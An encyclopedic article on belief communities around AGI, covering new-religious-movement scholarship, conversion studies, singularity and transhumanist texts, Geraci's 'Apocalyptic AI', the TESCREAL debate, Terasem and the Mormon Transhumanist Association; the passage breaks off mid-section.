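# Religious and quasi-religious belief communities around AGI and their influence

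## How scholars study new religions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Communities have formed around the prospect of both, and their members expect a machine to save, judge, replace or destroy humanity. Some call themselves churches, such as Way of the Future, which the engineer Anthony Levandowski set up for the worship of a superintelligent AI. The Mormon Transhumanist Association combines Mormonism with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome aging, death and other biological limits. The rationalist community, a network centered on the web forum LessWrong, worries about the danger of superintelligence and rejects the word religion. The Zizians, a small group linked to several violent deaths, came from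 its fringe. Successionists want AI to inherit the future even if humans die out. Other people have taken a chatbot as their spiritual guide, some staff at AI companies describe their work in terms of salvation or doom, and the investor Peter Thiel has lectured on AI and the Antichrist. Sociologists and historians of religion have spent more than sixty years studying groups that seemed just as odd to outsiders, and most of the concepts they developed also apply to these communities.

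### Why scholars avoid the word "cult"

"Cult" was once a technical term. The sociologist Colin Campbell's entry *Cult*, in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, traces it to Howard Becker, who in 1932 used the word for small, short-lived groups with private beliefs and little organization. That usage ended after November 1978, when Jim Jones and more than 900 of his followers in the Peoples Temple died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them by drinking cyanide. In *Religious Movements*, the British sociologist Eileen Barker (1986) wrote that newspapers had earlier treated new religions separately, but after Jonestown lumped them together as "cults", so that the worst features of each seemed to belong to all. Two months after the deaths, a survey in Washington, DC, included a made-up cult in a list of real movements. One respondent in ten claimed to have heard of it,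 and more than a quarter disliked it.

Because the word "cult" can turn people against a group, even one that does not exist, scholars instead use "new religious movement" (NRM) for a religion of recent origin outside the established traditions. This term is also imperfect. The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*'s entry *New Religious Movements* acknowledges that many such groups recombine old ideas and that many are not religious in the traditional sense. It adds that today's movements often decide consciously whether to present themselves as religious and whether to seek legal status as religious bodies. A group's own label is therefore partly strategic, whether the group is a registered AI church or a movement that objects to being compared to a religion.

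### What counts as religious

Scholars define religion by its content or by its function. The anthropologist Edward Tylor gave the classic definition by content in 1871, when he defined religion as belief in spiritual beings. Lofland and Stark (1965) used a looser version in *Becoming a World-Saver*. In a psychiatric outlook, they argued, a person's troubles come from the psyche, and in a political outlook they come from the social structure. In a religious outlook, both the source and the solution lie in a realm that nobody could ever see. Most beliefs about superintelligence fail this test, because engineers would build the machine and anyone with access could inspect it.

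Functional definitions classify a set of beliefs as a religion by what it does for the people who hold it. In the best-known one, from 1912, Émile Durkheim defined religion as beliefs and practices about sacred things that unite their followers in a single moral community. This definition does not require a god, so a movement with a shared account of human destiny and strong duties among its members may qualify. Scholars often call such a movement quasi-religious, meaning that it serves some of the functions of a religion without claiming to be one.

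Functional definitions of religion are weak because they include too much. Harrison-Clarke (2025), in *Is AI a Religion?*, recounts an interview in which the broadcaster Tucker Carlson told Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI was obviously a religion because it gives more certain answers than any person can. That standard would also include reference works such as tables of logarithms. Harrison-Clarke, who studies religion as people live it day to day, rejects Carlson's claim but takes seriously how easily AI acquires religious authority. Shipley (2026), in *The Guru in Your Pocket*, also asks how people come to find authority, meaning and belonging in a new source, rather than looking for a checklist that defines religion.

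The historian of religion Ann Taves avoids the dispute over what counts as a religion by starting with something more basic. *Religious Experience Reconsidered* (2009) begins with the observation that people set certain things apart as special. They protect these things with taboos, treat them as unlike anything else of their kind, or refuse to trade them. Sometimes they also combine special things into a path toward a goal, with practices for following it. The researcher then asks who deems the result religious, and why. For an AI community, this method replaces "is this a religion?" with questions that researchers can answer, such as which ideas members will not joke about and whether the religious label comes from believers, critics or a tax office. The method's limitation is that people also set apart many ordinary things, such as wedding rings, so finding that a group treats something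 as special establishes very little until the researcher sees what members build on it.

### Audiences, clients and members

Groups also differ in how much they ask of people. In 1985, the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge distinguished three levels of "cult". They used the word to mean only "new religion", as Patheos points out in *Ethics and Community*. An audience cult has virtually no organization, and its members may never meet. *Cults and Sects* gives the example of a popular author's or lecturer's following. In a client cult, an organized provider sells or gives a particular service, such as spiritual guidance, to people who are only loosely tied to one another. A cult movement tries to meet all of its adherents' spiritual needs, and some also take up most of their adherents' time.

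The same ideas can exist at all three levels at once. An audience forms around a best-selling book about the singularity, the predicted point at which machines improve themselves so fast that no one can foresee the human future. A company that freezes the dead in the hope that future technology will revive them has clients, and a transhumanist church has members. Stark and Bainbridge tied religion to supernatural assumptions, so their scale fits secular AI groups only by analogy. It is still useful for avoiding the common error of counting a famous writer's readers as a sect's recruits.

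Campbell coined the term "cultic milieu" in 1972 for a society's underground of unorthodox belief and the magazines, lectures and informal meetings that connect it. He described it as the place where "deviant science meets deviant religion". Organized groups usually form out of this milieu and dissolve back into it, while the people and ideas stay in circulation. Shared reading and seekership hold the milieu together. Lofland and Stark, who introduced the word "seekership", defined it as floundering among religious alternatives. Campbell objects that seekers see some truth in every doctrine and regard each move to a new one as progress. On either view, a single group's membership is a poor measure of how far its ideas have spread. Beliefs about AI now spread through forums, newsletters and conferences, much as occult beliefs spread through pamphlets and lecture halls.

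### Expecting a new world

Many of these groups are millenarian, meaning they believe that the present order will soon end and a perfected world will replace it. The historian Catherine Wessinger distinguishes two forms. In catastrophic millennialism, humanity is too corrupt or weak to fix itself, so a superhuman power must destroy the old order before the saved can enter the new one. In progressive millennialism, people working in line with a superhuman plan build the new order step by step. Wessinger does not consider the progressive form harmless, since believers impatient with the pace of progress have sometimes used violence to speed it up.

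Technological optimists who expect AI to end disease and death fit the progressive type fairly well, and the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci has argued that they borrow the structure of their hopes from Jewish and Christian apocalypse. People who expect AI to kill everyone fit Wessinger's catastrophic type less well, because they often don't expect the redeemed remnant and new world that it includes.

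How a movement regards the society around it matters as much as what it expects. Dawson, in *The Nature of New Religious Movements*, reprints Roy Wallis's division of new religions into world-affirming, world-accommodating and world-rejecting movements. World-affirming movements accept society's goals and promise to help people reach them. World-accommodating ones are mostly indifferent to society. World-rejecting ones consider the present order corrupt, often expect its imminent transformation, and tend to draw members into communal life. Wallis also noticed that movements that believe the end is near court people with power, because they don't have time to save the world by converting individuals. The Unification Church, the Korean movement of Sun Myung Moon, tried to place members as advisers to prominent American politicians for this reason. A secular group that believes it has only a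 few years left has the same reason to court the powerful.

### The Lofland–Stark model of conversion

The most influential account of how people join also came from a study of the Unification Church. Lofland and Stark studied its first American following, a few dozen people on the West Coast who expected God to restore the world by 1967, and disguised the names of the group and its members. They carried out participant observation from early 1962 to mid-1963 and interviewed converts, relatives, workmates and people who had visited and left. They had full information on 15 of the 21 people who had converted by mid-1963. They proposed seven conditions for full conversion, each of which further narrows the pool of potential converts. They thought that all seven were necessary and that together they were sufficient.

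1. *Tension.* The person feels a lasting and acute gap between life as it is and life as it ought to be. Elmer, a plywood worker who saw himself as an intellectual and a young Edison, had failed at college twice.
2. *A religious way of solving problems.* People who explained their troubles in psychiatric or political terms did not convert. One former soldier went back and forth between the group's headquarters and a veterans' psychiatric ward, unable to choose.
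3. *Seekership.* Existing churches have disappointed the person, who is looking for something better. One convert had been attending a Religious Science service in the morning and a fundamentalist one in the evening.
4. *A turning point.* A move, a lost job, an illness or the end of a course of study has cleared away old obligations. Merwin's boarding-house venture had just ended in bankruptcy.
5. *Bonds with members.* Friendship or attraction comes before belief. After the missionary, "Miss Lee", had won over a housewife called Bertha, the faith passed to two of Bertha's neighbors, then to one neighbor's husband, then to his workmate Elmer. Conversion, Lofland and Stark wrote, "was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends."
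6. *Weak bonds outside.* Nobody close to the convert objects, or the convert avoids telling them. A newly married student broke with the group in tears for his wife's sake while still thinking its message was probably true.
7. *Intensive interaction.* The first six conditions produce someone who professes the belief. Daily contact with committed members produces someone who works for it. Miss Lee's first followers gave verbal assent for months and became active only after she moved in with two of them.

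The Lofland-Stark model of conversion was drawn from one tiny group, with no comparison group, so it cannot show that converts were tenser or more restless than their neighbors. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested it on American followers of Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement whose members did not live communally. Snow spent a year and a half inside the movement, and the pair coded 504 testimonies from its newspaper. Spiritual problems such as a lack of purpose were recalled by 69 percent of the converts, but many said they had discovered these problems only after joining, which weakens the support for the model's tension condition. One had "thought I was pretty cool" before joining. Among the 330 testimonies with enough detail, only 22 percent came from people with a religious outlook or a history of seeking, while friends or relatives had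 recruited 82 percent. The newspaper is a skewed source because it existed partly to attract recruits, though its editors had no obvious reason to hide the seekers.

McKinnon argues in *The sociology of conversion narratives* that converts tell their story in the language they learned through conversion, so the story is weak evidence of what caused it. This applies equally to an AI believer's account of the essay that changed their life and a former believer's account of having been fooled. Only the social half of the model has held up. Rudy (1984) compared ten case studies and found that only two conditions, bonds with members and intensive interaction, seemed indispensable.

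### Barker's study and the brainwashing theory

In the 1970s, the popular explanation for conversion was that cults brainwashed people, and worried parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they recanted. Barker (2011) describes in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* how she came to test this explanation. A member of the Unification Church in London complained to her that a sociologist was about to lecture on the movement, relying only on press reports and one disaffected former member. She replied that researchers had little choice if the movement was closed to them, and he asked whether she would study it herself. It took about two years to secure her terms, which included independent funding and a complete list of British members from which to draw a random sample.

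Barker gave questionnaires to members and to control groups, held interviews that usually lasted eight hours or more, and lived in the movement's centers for days or weeks at a time. The BRIN catalogue of British religious data lists questionnaires from 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend. The decisive evidence came from following more than a thousand people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979, where the brainwashing was supposed to happen. Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years.

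A smaller American study had similar results. Galanter (1980), in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, tested guests during a 21-day sequence of Unification workshops. After the first two days 71 percent dropped out, and 9 percent eventually joined. Those who joined believed no more strongly and felt no closer to the group than those who dropped out late, but they had weaker personal ties outside it. Because Galanter did not rely on what converts remembered afterwards, his results are better evidence for Lofland and Stark's sixth condition than their own data.

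These numbers contradicted the strong form of the brainwashing theory, which held that the techniques were irresistible and their effects irreversible. Most sociologists abandoned it, but some psychologists and psychiatrists went on defending it. Barker complained in 1986 that they often relied on former members who had been through deprogramming, whereas members who left by their own choice gave noticeably milder accounts. Barker's figures were still compatible with the workshops having an effect, since one guest in ten is a considerable share to draw into a life of full-time fundraising and arranged marriage. Barker herself thought that neither total control nor wholly free choice was a likely explanation. The figures also leave open a narrower claim, that an intense group can make leaving very hard for the few who stay longest. *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) holds that, besides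 friendship, the group's religious teaching drew a considerable number of converts, although outsiders tended to ignore it.

### Is transhumanism a new religion?

In 2026, Calvin Mercer and Tracy Trothen, scholars of religion and ethics, applied the concept of an NRM directly to AI in *“New” New Religious Movements*. They find several features of an NRM in transhumanism, including a shared ideology of transcendence through technology, a story of human destiny, influential "prophets" and manifestos that function almost as scripture. But they also note that transhumanism sides with mainstream science and consists of loose networks, conferences and think tanks. Its followers do not live apart or guard the movement's boundaries closely, and it has no central charismatic authority, meaning a leader whose followers believe they have exceptional gifts. Mercer and Trothen conclude that transhumanism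 is a kind of faith but probably not, at present, an organized NRM.

They say some groups within it arguably are. Their examples include the Christian and Mormon Transhumanist Associations, Terasem, the Turing Church, Theta Noir, the Church of Perpetual Life and the Church of Molt, a church for AI systems. In *Religious Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement*, Lemasters (2024) had already used the Mormon association as a case for models that predict which new religions succeed.

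The judgment seems right, but it rests on a narrow comparison. The markers that transhumanism lacks come from the Unification Church, the Peoples Temple and Hare Krishna, tight-knit movements of the 1960s and 1970s. On Stark and Bainbridge's scale, a loose network with famous authors is an ordinary audience cult, with some clients and a few small cult movements attached. Calling transhumanism a faith depends on defining faith by its function, as trust, hope and ultimate concern. Someone who thinks religion requires a god can accept all of Mercer and Trothen's observations and still not call transhumanism a faith.

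### Religious form and truth

None of this bears directly on whether the beliefs are true. Barker could study how people came to accept Moon as the Messiah without judging whether he was. She appealed to Max Weber's principle that researchers should keep their own values out of their descriptions, so that anyone could check the data and reach a similar result. Inferring that a belief is false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The 1945 warning that a single weapon could destroy a city, and that humanity might end itself with such weapons, resembled an apocalyptic prophecy but described a real weapon.

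How people came to hold a belief can still matter, in a more limited way. If people in a group take a claim from friends they see every day, and would be equally likely to believe it whether it was true or false, then their shared belief is not evidence for or against it. The claim has to be judged on whatever other arguments and data there are. The same applies to people who dismiss the danger or the promise of AI because everyone they know does.

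In each case, then, showing that a belief has a religious form does not show that it is false, though it can be a reason to check how the belief was formed. Beliefs about AI can often be tested further than beliefs about Moon could. No workshop study could settle whether he was the Messiah, but if someone claims that machines will do a certain kind of work by a certain year, anyone can check when that year comes.

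## Transhumanism and belief in the singularity

The belief that superintelligent machines will save humanity goes back to a handful of texts, most of them by scientists and engineers. Several of the writers expected technology to end death, remake the world and give history a purpose, as earlier generations had expected God to do. Scholars disagree about how much this resemblance to religion explains.

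### The doctrine in its primary texts

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) was a Moscow librarian who published almost nothing in his lifetime; followers published his *Philosophy of the Common Task* after his death. A devout Orthodox Christian, he thought God meant people to carry out the resurrection themselves, using science to gather the scattered particles of the dead and rebuild their bodies. Each generation would restore its parents. The Earth could not hold everyone who had ever lived, so humanity would also have to settle other planets. All the dead would be resurrected, provided that the living stopped fighting one another and took up the task. Fedorov and the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky belong to a loose tradition that scholars now call Russian cosmism. Fedorov did not have thinking machines in mind, and the later English-language authors seem to have reached similar hopes without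 reading him.

The idea of an ultraintelligent machine comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

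Good promised the whole human species a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Another writer had put the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes to the world at 100 billion pounds or more, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million Keyneses. But he added that its value could be positive or negative, since it might also make the human race redundant.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument shows only that the machine could design a better one, not how much better, how soon or with how much effort. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may slow down instead of exploding. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (Crockford 2021) describes a version of this objection by the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2017 that bottlenecks and diminishing returns would keep progress roughly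 linear. Chollet also argued that AI is hyperspecialized, so that a program built to play Go can do nothing else. General-purpose models have since disproved that claim, but the dispute about returns continues. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist forum LessWrong and is among those most convinced of the danger, also treats the growth of self-improving intelligence as an open problem.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, expected machines to outcompete people, above all in space, and offered people a way to join them. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) counted 40 billion neurons in the human nervous system, each able to switch a thousand times a second. He put their combined power at 40 trillion bits per second, about a million times that of a typical research computer of the day. The price of an electronic switch was falling tenfold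 every five years, and he expected it to fall faster for a while. He therefore predicted that a million dollars would buy hardware equal to a human brain within ten years. He thought that human culture, but not human genes, would eventually inherit the universe. This idea makes him a forerunner of successionism.

For "the egomaniacs among us", Moravec described an operation:

1. A surgeon, probably a machine, opens the skull of a fully conscious patient and examines a clump of about 100 neurons.
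2. It writes a program that simulates the clump and wires the program into the brain alongside the original.
3. The patient presses a button to switch between the two and, noticing no difference, lets the surgeon remove the neurons.
4. The surgeon repeats this clump by clump until the mind runs entirely on a computer.

The mind could then think a thousand times faster, travel by radio and keep backup copies, which would make personal death "virtually meaningless".

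Replacing the brain gradually is supposed to remove any moment at which the patient could have died. This argument relies on the view that a person is a pattern that any suitable hardware can carry. Moravec's own examples show the difficulty with this view. He allowed that the uploaded program could run on a thousand machines at once, but then a thousand people would have an equal claim to be the patient, and they could not all be the same person. In the long run, he expected uploaded people to swap memories and skills until they lost their individuality and merged into a "community mind", which would leave few separate people to benefit from the personal immortality that uploading offers. He thought this mind might eventually convert the whole universe into a thinking entity.

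Pohl and Moravec (1993), in *Souls in Silicon*, brought the idea to readers of *Omni*, a popular science magazine. They replaced the clump-by-clump surgery with a fine comb of electrodes between the two halves of the brain. A computer connected to the comb learns the patient's mind and takes over as the brain fails. The patient, nearly 90, wakes to hear a doctor say, "Welcome to immortality." They also warned that the comb would miss important parts of the brain and that nobody yet knew how to join nerves to wires.

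People who liked such ideas found one another through the Extropians, a group that formed in 1988 around a magazine co-founded by the philosopher Max More and later ran an institute and an email list. "Extropy" was their word for the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. They promised unlimited expansion and self-transformation to individuals who took charge of their own improvement through reason, new technology and free markets. More presented this outlook as a replacement for religion. The email list worked much like Campbell's cultic milieu. In one archived message, *Moravec's Mind Age*, Easton (1997) shared a review of a Moravec manuscript that a publisher had dropped.

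The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that he and John von Neumann had talked of technology approaching a "singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word to superhuman intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that wake up, networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought humanity might die out, or survive in a condition like that of animals today. In the best case, people would become their own successors and live as long as the universe allows, though a mind that kept growing for so long would have little in common with the person it had been.

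The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned Vinge's singularity into a stage in the history of the universe. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) divides that history into six epochs. The first four are physics and chemistry, life, brains, and technology. In the fifth, human and machine intelligence merge, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads outward until the universe "wakes up". Kurzweil attributes this progress to a "law of accelerating returns", by which each advance supplies better tools for making the next, so the pace keeps rising. The law generalizes Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil expects the singularity around 2045 and offers its benefits to anyone who lives that long. Like Fedorov a century earlier, he also treats resurrection as an engineering project, in which future computers might simulate the dead so closely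 that they would count as the same people.

### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci calls the doctrine of Moravec and Kurzweil "Apocalyptic AI". He argues three points about it, which need different kinds of evidence: that it resembles ancient apocalypses, that it descends from them, and that it has won attention and money for robotics and AI.

Geraci compares the two men's books with Jewish and Christian texts such as 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and Revelation. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three elements in the ancient texts: alienation in the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies to live in it. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) adds a divided universe to the start of this list.

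| Element | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Divided universe | Good and evil are at war | Mind is valuable, and the body holds it back |
| Corrupt present | Evil rules, and the faithful suffer and die | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die with what they know |
| Coming break and new world | God will soon overthrow this order and set up a kingdom | Evolution will soon bring the singularity and a world of intelligent machines |
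| Purified bodies | The righteous live forever in glorified bodies | Uploaded minds live forever in machines |

Geraci and Robinson also find a parallel in the order of events. Moravec expected robots to give people a comfortable, Eden-like life before machines replaced biological life altogether, much as some Christians expect Jesus to reign on Earth for a thousand years before its final destruction.

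The best evidence that the wish to leave the body descends from Christianity, rather than merely resembling Christian belief, is a comparison with Japan. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) describes Shinto priests holding rituals for new factory robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori writing that robots have the Buddha-nature. In Shinto and Buddhism, manufactured objects can share in the sacred, and Japanese hopes were more about living alongside robots than escaping into them. If the wish to leave the body followed from the engineering alone, it should be equally common wherever people build robots. Still, two cultures are a small sample. Geraci's *Engineering Prophecies* identifies science fiction by Arthur C. Clarke and others as a more direct influence on Moravec. That fiction may have carried Christian themes, so the descent is plausible but indirect.

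Geraci also looked for the doctrine among people who work with robots. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had made his career, many people told him they had never discussed these claims before, though many of the older faculty had read Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). In his online survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 percent had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book. Geraci's book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) drew on interviews with users of the virtual world Second Life. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, many of them wished to live there, or somewhere similar, forever. Among the engineers, the doctrine seems to be a familiar idea rather than a faith that guides daily work. Geraci concedes that robotics research does not depend on it.

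Geraci's evidence on money and influence comes mostly from the United States. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favor of the nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with a doubling of federal spending on nanotechnology research. William Sims Bainbridge, the sociologist who with Rodney Stark had sorted cults into audience cults, client cults and cult movements, helped organize conferences on human enhancement at the National Science Foundation. He later helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that hoped to make uploading possible. Google and several entrepreneurs funded Singularity University, on a NASA campus in California, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate program.

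The doctrine clearly reached people with money and power, but whether it changed what they funded is harder to show. Nanotechnology also had conventional backers, and nobody knows what Congress would have spent on it without Kurzweil. There is better evidence that the doctrine won attention, though not always agreement. In 2008 the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity, in which most contributors thought it very distant or impossible.

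### Technological millenarianism

Susannah Crockford places the singularity in a longer history of technological millenarianism, which she defines as the belief that new technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of humanity. The category includes eugenics and cryonics as well as AI. In the nineteenth-century Oneida Community, John Humphrey Noyes matched couples to breed physically and spiritually better children, and the participants saw themselves as "martyrs to science". Cryonics remained marginal. By 2014, there were 250 frozen bodies in the United States, and another 1,500 people had made arrangements to be frozen.

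Crockford's optimists correspond to Wessinger's progressive millennialists, and she calls the pessimists' outlook apocalyptic. She also notes that ancient apocalypses condemn the present order as evil, whereas believers in the singularity find it ignorant and inadequate, a difference that Geraci's table leaves out. This probably makes believers in the singularity more inclined to seek further research than to fight enemies. Crockford describes forecasting from trends such as Moore's law as the central practice of technological millenarianism. Gordon Moore himself expected in 2015 that his trend would level off within a decade or so.

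### Forecast or revelation?

Transhumanists reply that a naturalistic forecast differs from a revelation from God because forecasters reason from evidence and can revise their forecasts when the evidence changes. The primary texts give this reply some support. Vinge wrote that if he was wrong, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate its design. Good called his own paper speculative. According to Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent*, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that new data could still change his mind. Others disputed Vinge's claim that no one can see past the singularity. One contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* argued that people might still predict some simple things about posthuman minds.

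In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci grants that measurable trends are a better basis for prediction than a vision. He remains doubtful, partly because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. That is a weak reason, since failed predictions of Christ's return have no bearing on trends such as the price of transistors. He also judged in 2018 that the future Moravec predicted looked little closer than it had in the 1980s. That judgment now looks wrong about machine intelligence, though uploading a human mind is still a distant prospect.

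The transhumanist reply covers only the doctrine's forecasts. No trend in computing can show that the universe has a destiny, or that a simulation of a dead man is that man. Kurzweil has called this work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. When skeptics doubt the timetable, he answers that they see history as linear when it is exponential. Attributing their objection to a limited outlook makes it easy to avoid revising anything. People do not always revise the beliefs they could revise, and whether they will becomes clear only when a predicted date passes.

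Another objection to Geraci is that parallels with religion are easy to find. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, lists six stages of an end-times story: a soiled world, a prophecy, tribulation, a threat to human survival, divine or supernatural intervention, and utopia. The intervention can be secular, such as scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. This template is loose enough to fit almost any averted danger, including real ones. Thelot also fills some stages with the hopes of AI optimists and others with the fears of pessimists, so no single group has to believe the whole story. Thelot concludes from the fit that policymakers should give less weight to warnings about AI, but the same reasoning would justify giving less weight to warnings about asteroids.

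Geraci's comparison is harder to dismiss because its criteria are stricter. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, Geraci distinguishes true apocalyptic belief, which expects a new world to resolve the troubles of the old, from disaster films in which the world merely ends. Immortal bodies and the return of the dead are also specific promises that campaigns against malaria do not make. By this standard, Moravec and Kurzweil count as apocalyptic believers, Good barely does, and someone who expects AI simply to kill everyone does not. Still, fear of death may produce similar stories in many places without any borrowing from Christianity.

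Geraci's claim that Apocalyptic AI is a new religious movement is less convincing. He uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as negotiating what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman, which is broad enough to include nonreligious work such as much of zoology. Also, most people who hold these beliefs have read some books but haven't joined any group.

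### The TESCREAL argument

Geraci and Robinson report a different complaint, from the scholar Syed Mustafa Ali, that Geraci's analysis misses the history and politics of race and colonialism. Race is also central to a later paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), in which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that seven linked ideologies drive the pursuit of AGI and are rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians want to bring about a good singularity, and "cosmism" here means a modern version that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel promotes. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to do the most good, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

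Gebru and Torres trace transhumanism to eugenicists who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, also served as president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In their account, later transhumanists replaced breeding with technology, hoped to surpass humanity, and came to see AGI as the way to reach a posthuman utopia in space. Gebru and Torres object that this goal lets its supporters neglect harm to living people, such as exploited workers and the targets of biased systems. They want developers to give up AGI and build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly.

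Much of the evidence that these groups are connected is overlap in their members and funders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took part in Extropian discussions, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and wrote some of the arguments longtermists rely on. Yudkowsky went from the Extropians' mailing list to an institute devoted to the singularity, and then to LessWrong. Peter Thiel gave money to that institute and invested in the AI company DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest funder, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Ideas passed between the groups too. For example, Vinge and Yudkowsky both quote Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion. Crockford's earlier account also groups eugenics with the singularity.

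Critics of the acronym TESCREAL answer that it merges groups that oppose one another. The sociologist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh made this argument in 2023 and complained that the term ignored left-wing transhumanists such as Hughes. The groups also disagree sharply about AI. Kurzweil looks forward to the singularity, while Yudkowsky campaigns for an international halt to the research that might cause it. Effective accelerationists, who since 2022 have urged building advanced AI as fast as possible, treat effective altruists as opponents. Many effective altruists donate to global health and have no interest in mind uploading.

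The writer Adam Becker counters, according to Religion News Service, that people who predict doom serve the same interests as people who predict salvation, because both increase enthusiasm for AI. This may be true of the publicity they generate, but it is hard to reconcile with a campaign to make the product illegal.

Campbell's concept of the cultic milieu describes these groups better than treating them as a single bundle, because they share books, forums, donors and some members but disagree over doctrine. Transhumanism's roots in eugenics are well documented, while there is less evidence of such roots for the other groups.

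Gebru and Torres claim that ideology drives the race for AGI. Vinge offered a rival explanation in 1993, arguing that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that banning it would only ensure that someone else got there first. Each explanation may be right about a different period. Enthusiasts founded DeepMind and OpenAI when AGI was a fringe ambition, but commercial and military competition would probably keep the work going now even if all of them stopped believing in AGI.

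## Organized technological religions, from Terasem to Way of the Future

Most people who share transhumanist hopes have never joined a transhumanist organization. A few have founded churches and associations, and tax returns, membership counts and interviews show how much organized activity each group has had. Way of the Future had the least, although newspapers have written about it the most.

### Terasem

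Martine Rothblatt, who founded the satellite radio company Sirius and the drug company United Therapeutics, created Terasem with her wife, Bina Aspen Rothblatt. The name means "Earth seed", after Earthseed, a religion in Octavia Butler's science fiction. The movement's creed, the Truths of Terasem, centers on four statements: life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological, and love is essential. By "God is technological", the movement means that people are gradually making God by building technology that knows more, can do more and does more good.

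Terasem's main practice is keeping a record of oneself. Through a free website called LifeNaut, anyone can upload personal information to a "mindfile", and Terasem will also store a frozen sample of their DNA. Terasem hopes that future software will turn the mindfile into a conscious copy of the person, which could live in a computer or a new body. In a related project, CyBeRev, which should run for decades, psychologists judge how closely software built from such a record resembles the person. In 2010 the movement also presented BINA48, a talking robot that draws on 100 hours of Bina Aspen Rothblatt's speech and memories.

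Even a perfect result from CyBeRev would show only that the copy resembled the person, not that it was the same person or had any experiences. Moravec's imagined surgery at least copied the brain itself, but a mindfile holds only what someone wrote down or recorded, so the software would have to infer the rest.

The Rothblatts divided the work among three nonprofits. Terasem Movement, Inc., founded in 2002, ran workshops and CyBeRev from Florida. The Terasem Movement Foundation, set up in Vermont in 2004, runs LifeNaut. The religious body, Terasem Movement Transreligion, also dates from 2004 and aims to build a collective consciousness from "joyful immortal extensions" of everyone who joins. The secular foundation's stated purpose, reproduced in Granted AI's *Terasem Movement Foundation Inc*, similarly includes "diversity, unity, and joyful immortality" for biological and computer-based minds.

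Terasem regards every human being as a "joiner", so its size can't be judged by its own definition of membership. According to the tax returns in ProPublica's *Terasem Movement Foundation Inc*, the foundation received $97 in donations in 2019, $250 in 2020 and $951,993 in 2021. This pattern suggests one or two wealthy patrons, presumably the founders, rather than a congregation. The Florida nonprofit in ProPublica's *Terasem Movement* had $3.7 million at the end of 2020 and nothing a year later. In 2021 the foundation's assets grew by about $3.8 million more than its income can account for, so it probably absorbed the Florida nonprofit. In 2024 the foundation had one paid manager and three unpaid Rothblatts on its board, and it spent $271,000 more than it took in. Its remaining $4.9 million would cover losses of that size for about 18 years.

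### The Mormon Transhumanist Association

Mormonism suits transhumanism unusually well. Its founder, Joseph Smith, taught that God was once a man and that people can become gods, which Mormons call exaltation. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association affirm that science and technology are "among the means ordained of God" for reaching exaltation, including resurrection and the creation of new worlds. The Millennial Star's *The Mormon Transhumanist Association* reprints the affirmation. Lincoln Cannon, a software engineer and philosopher, co-founded the association and led it for its first ten years. When Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, asked him about the Christian resurrection of the dead and the singularity, Cannon replied, "In my mind they're the same thing," according to Epstein in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*.

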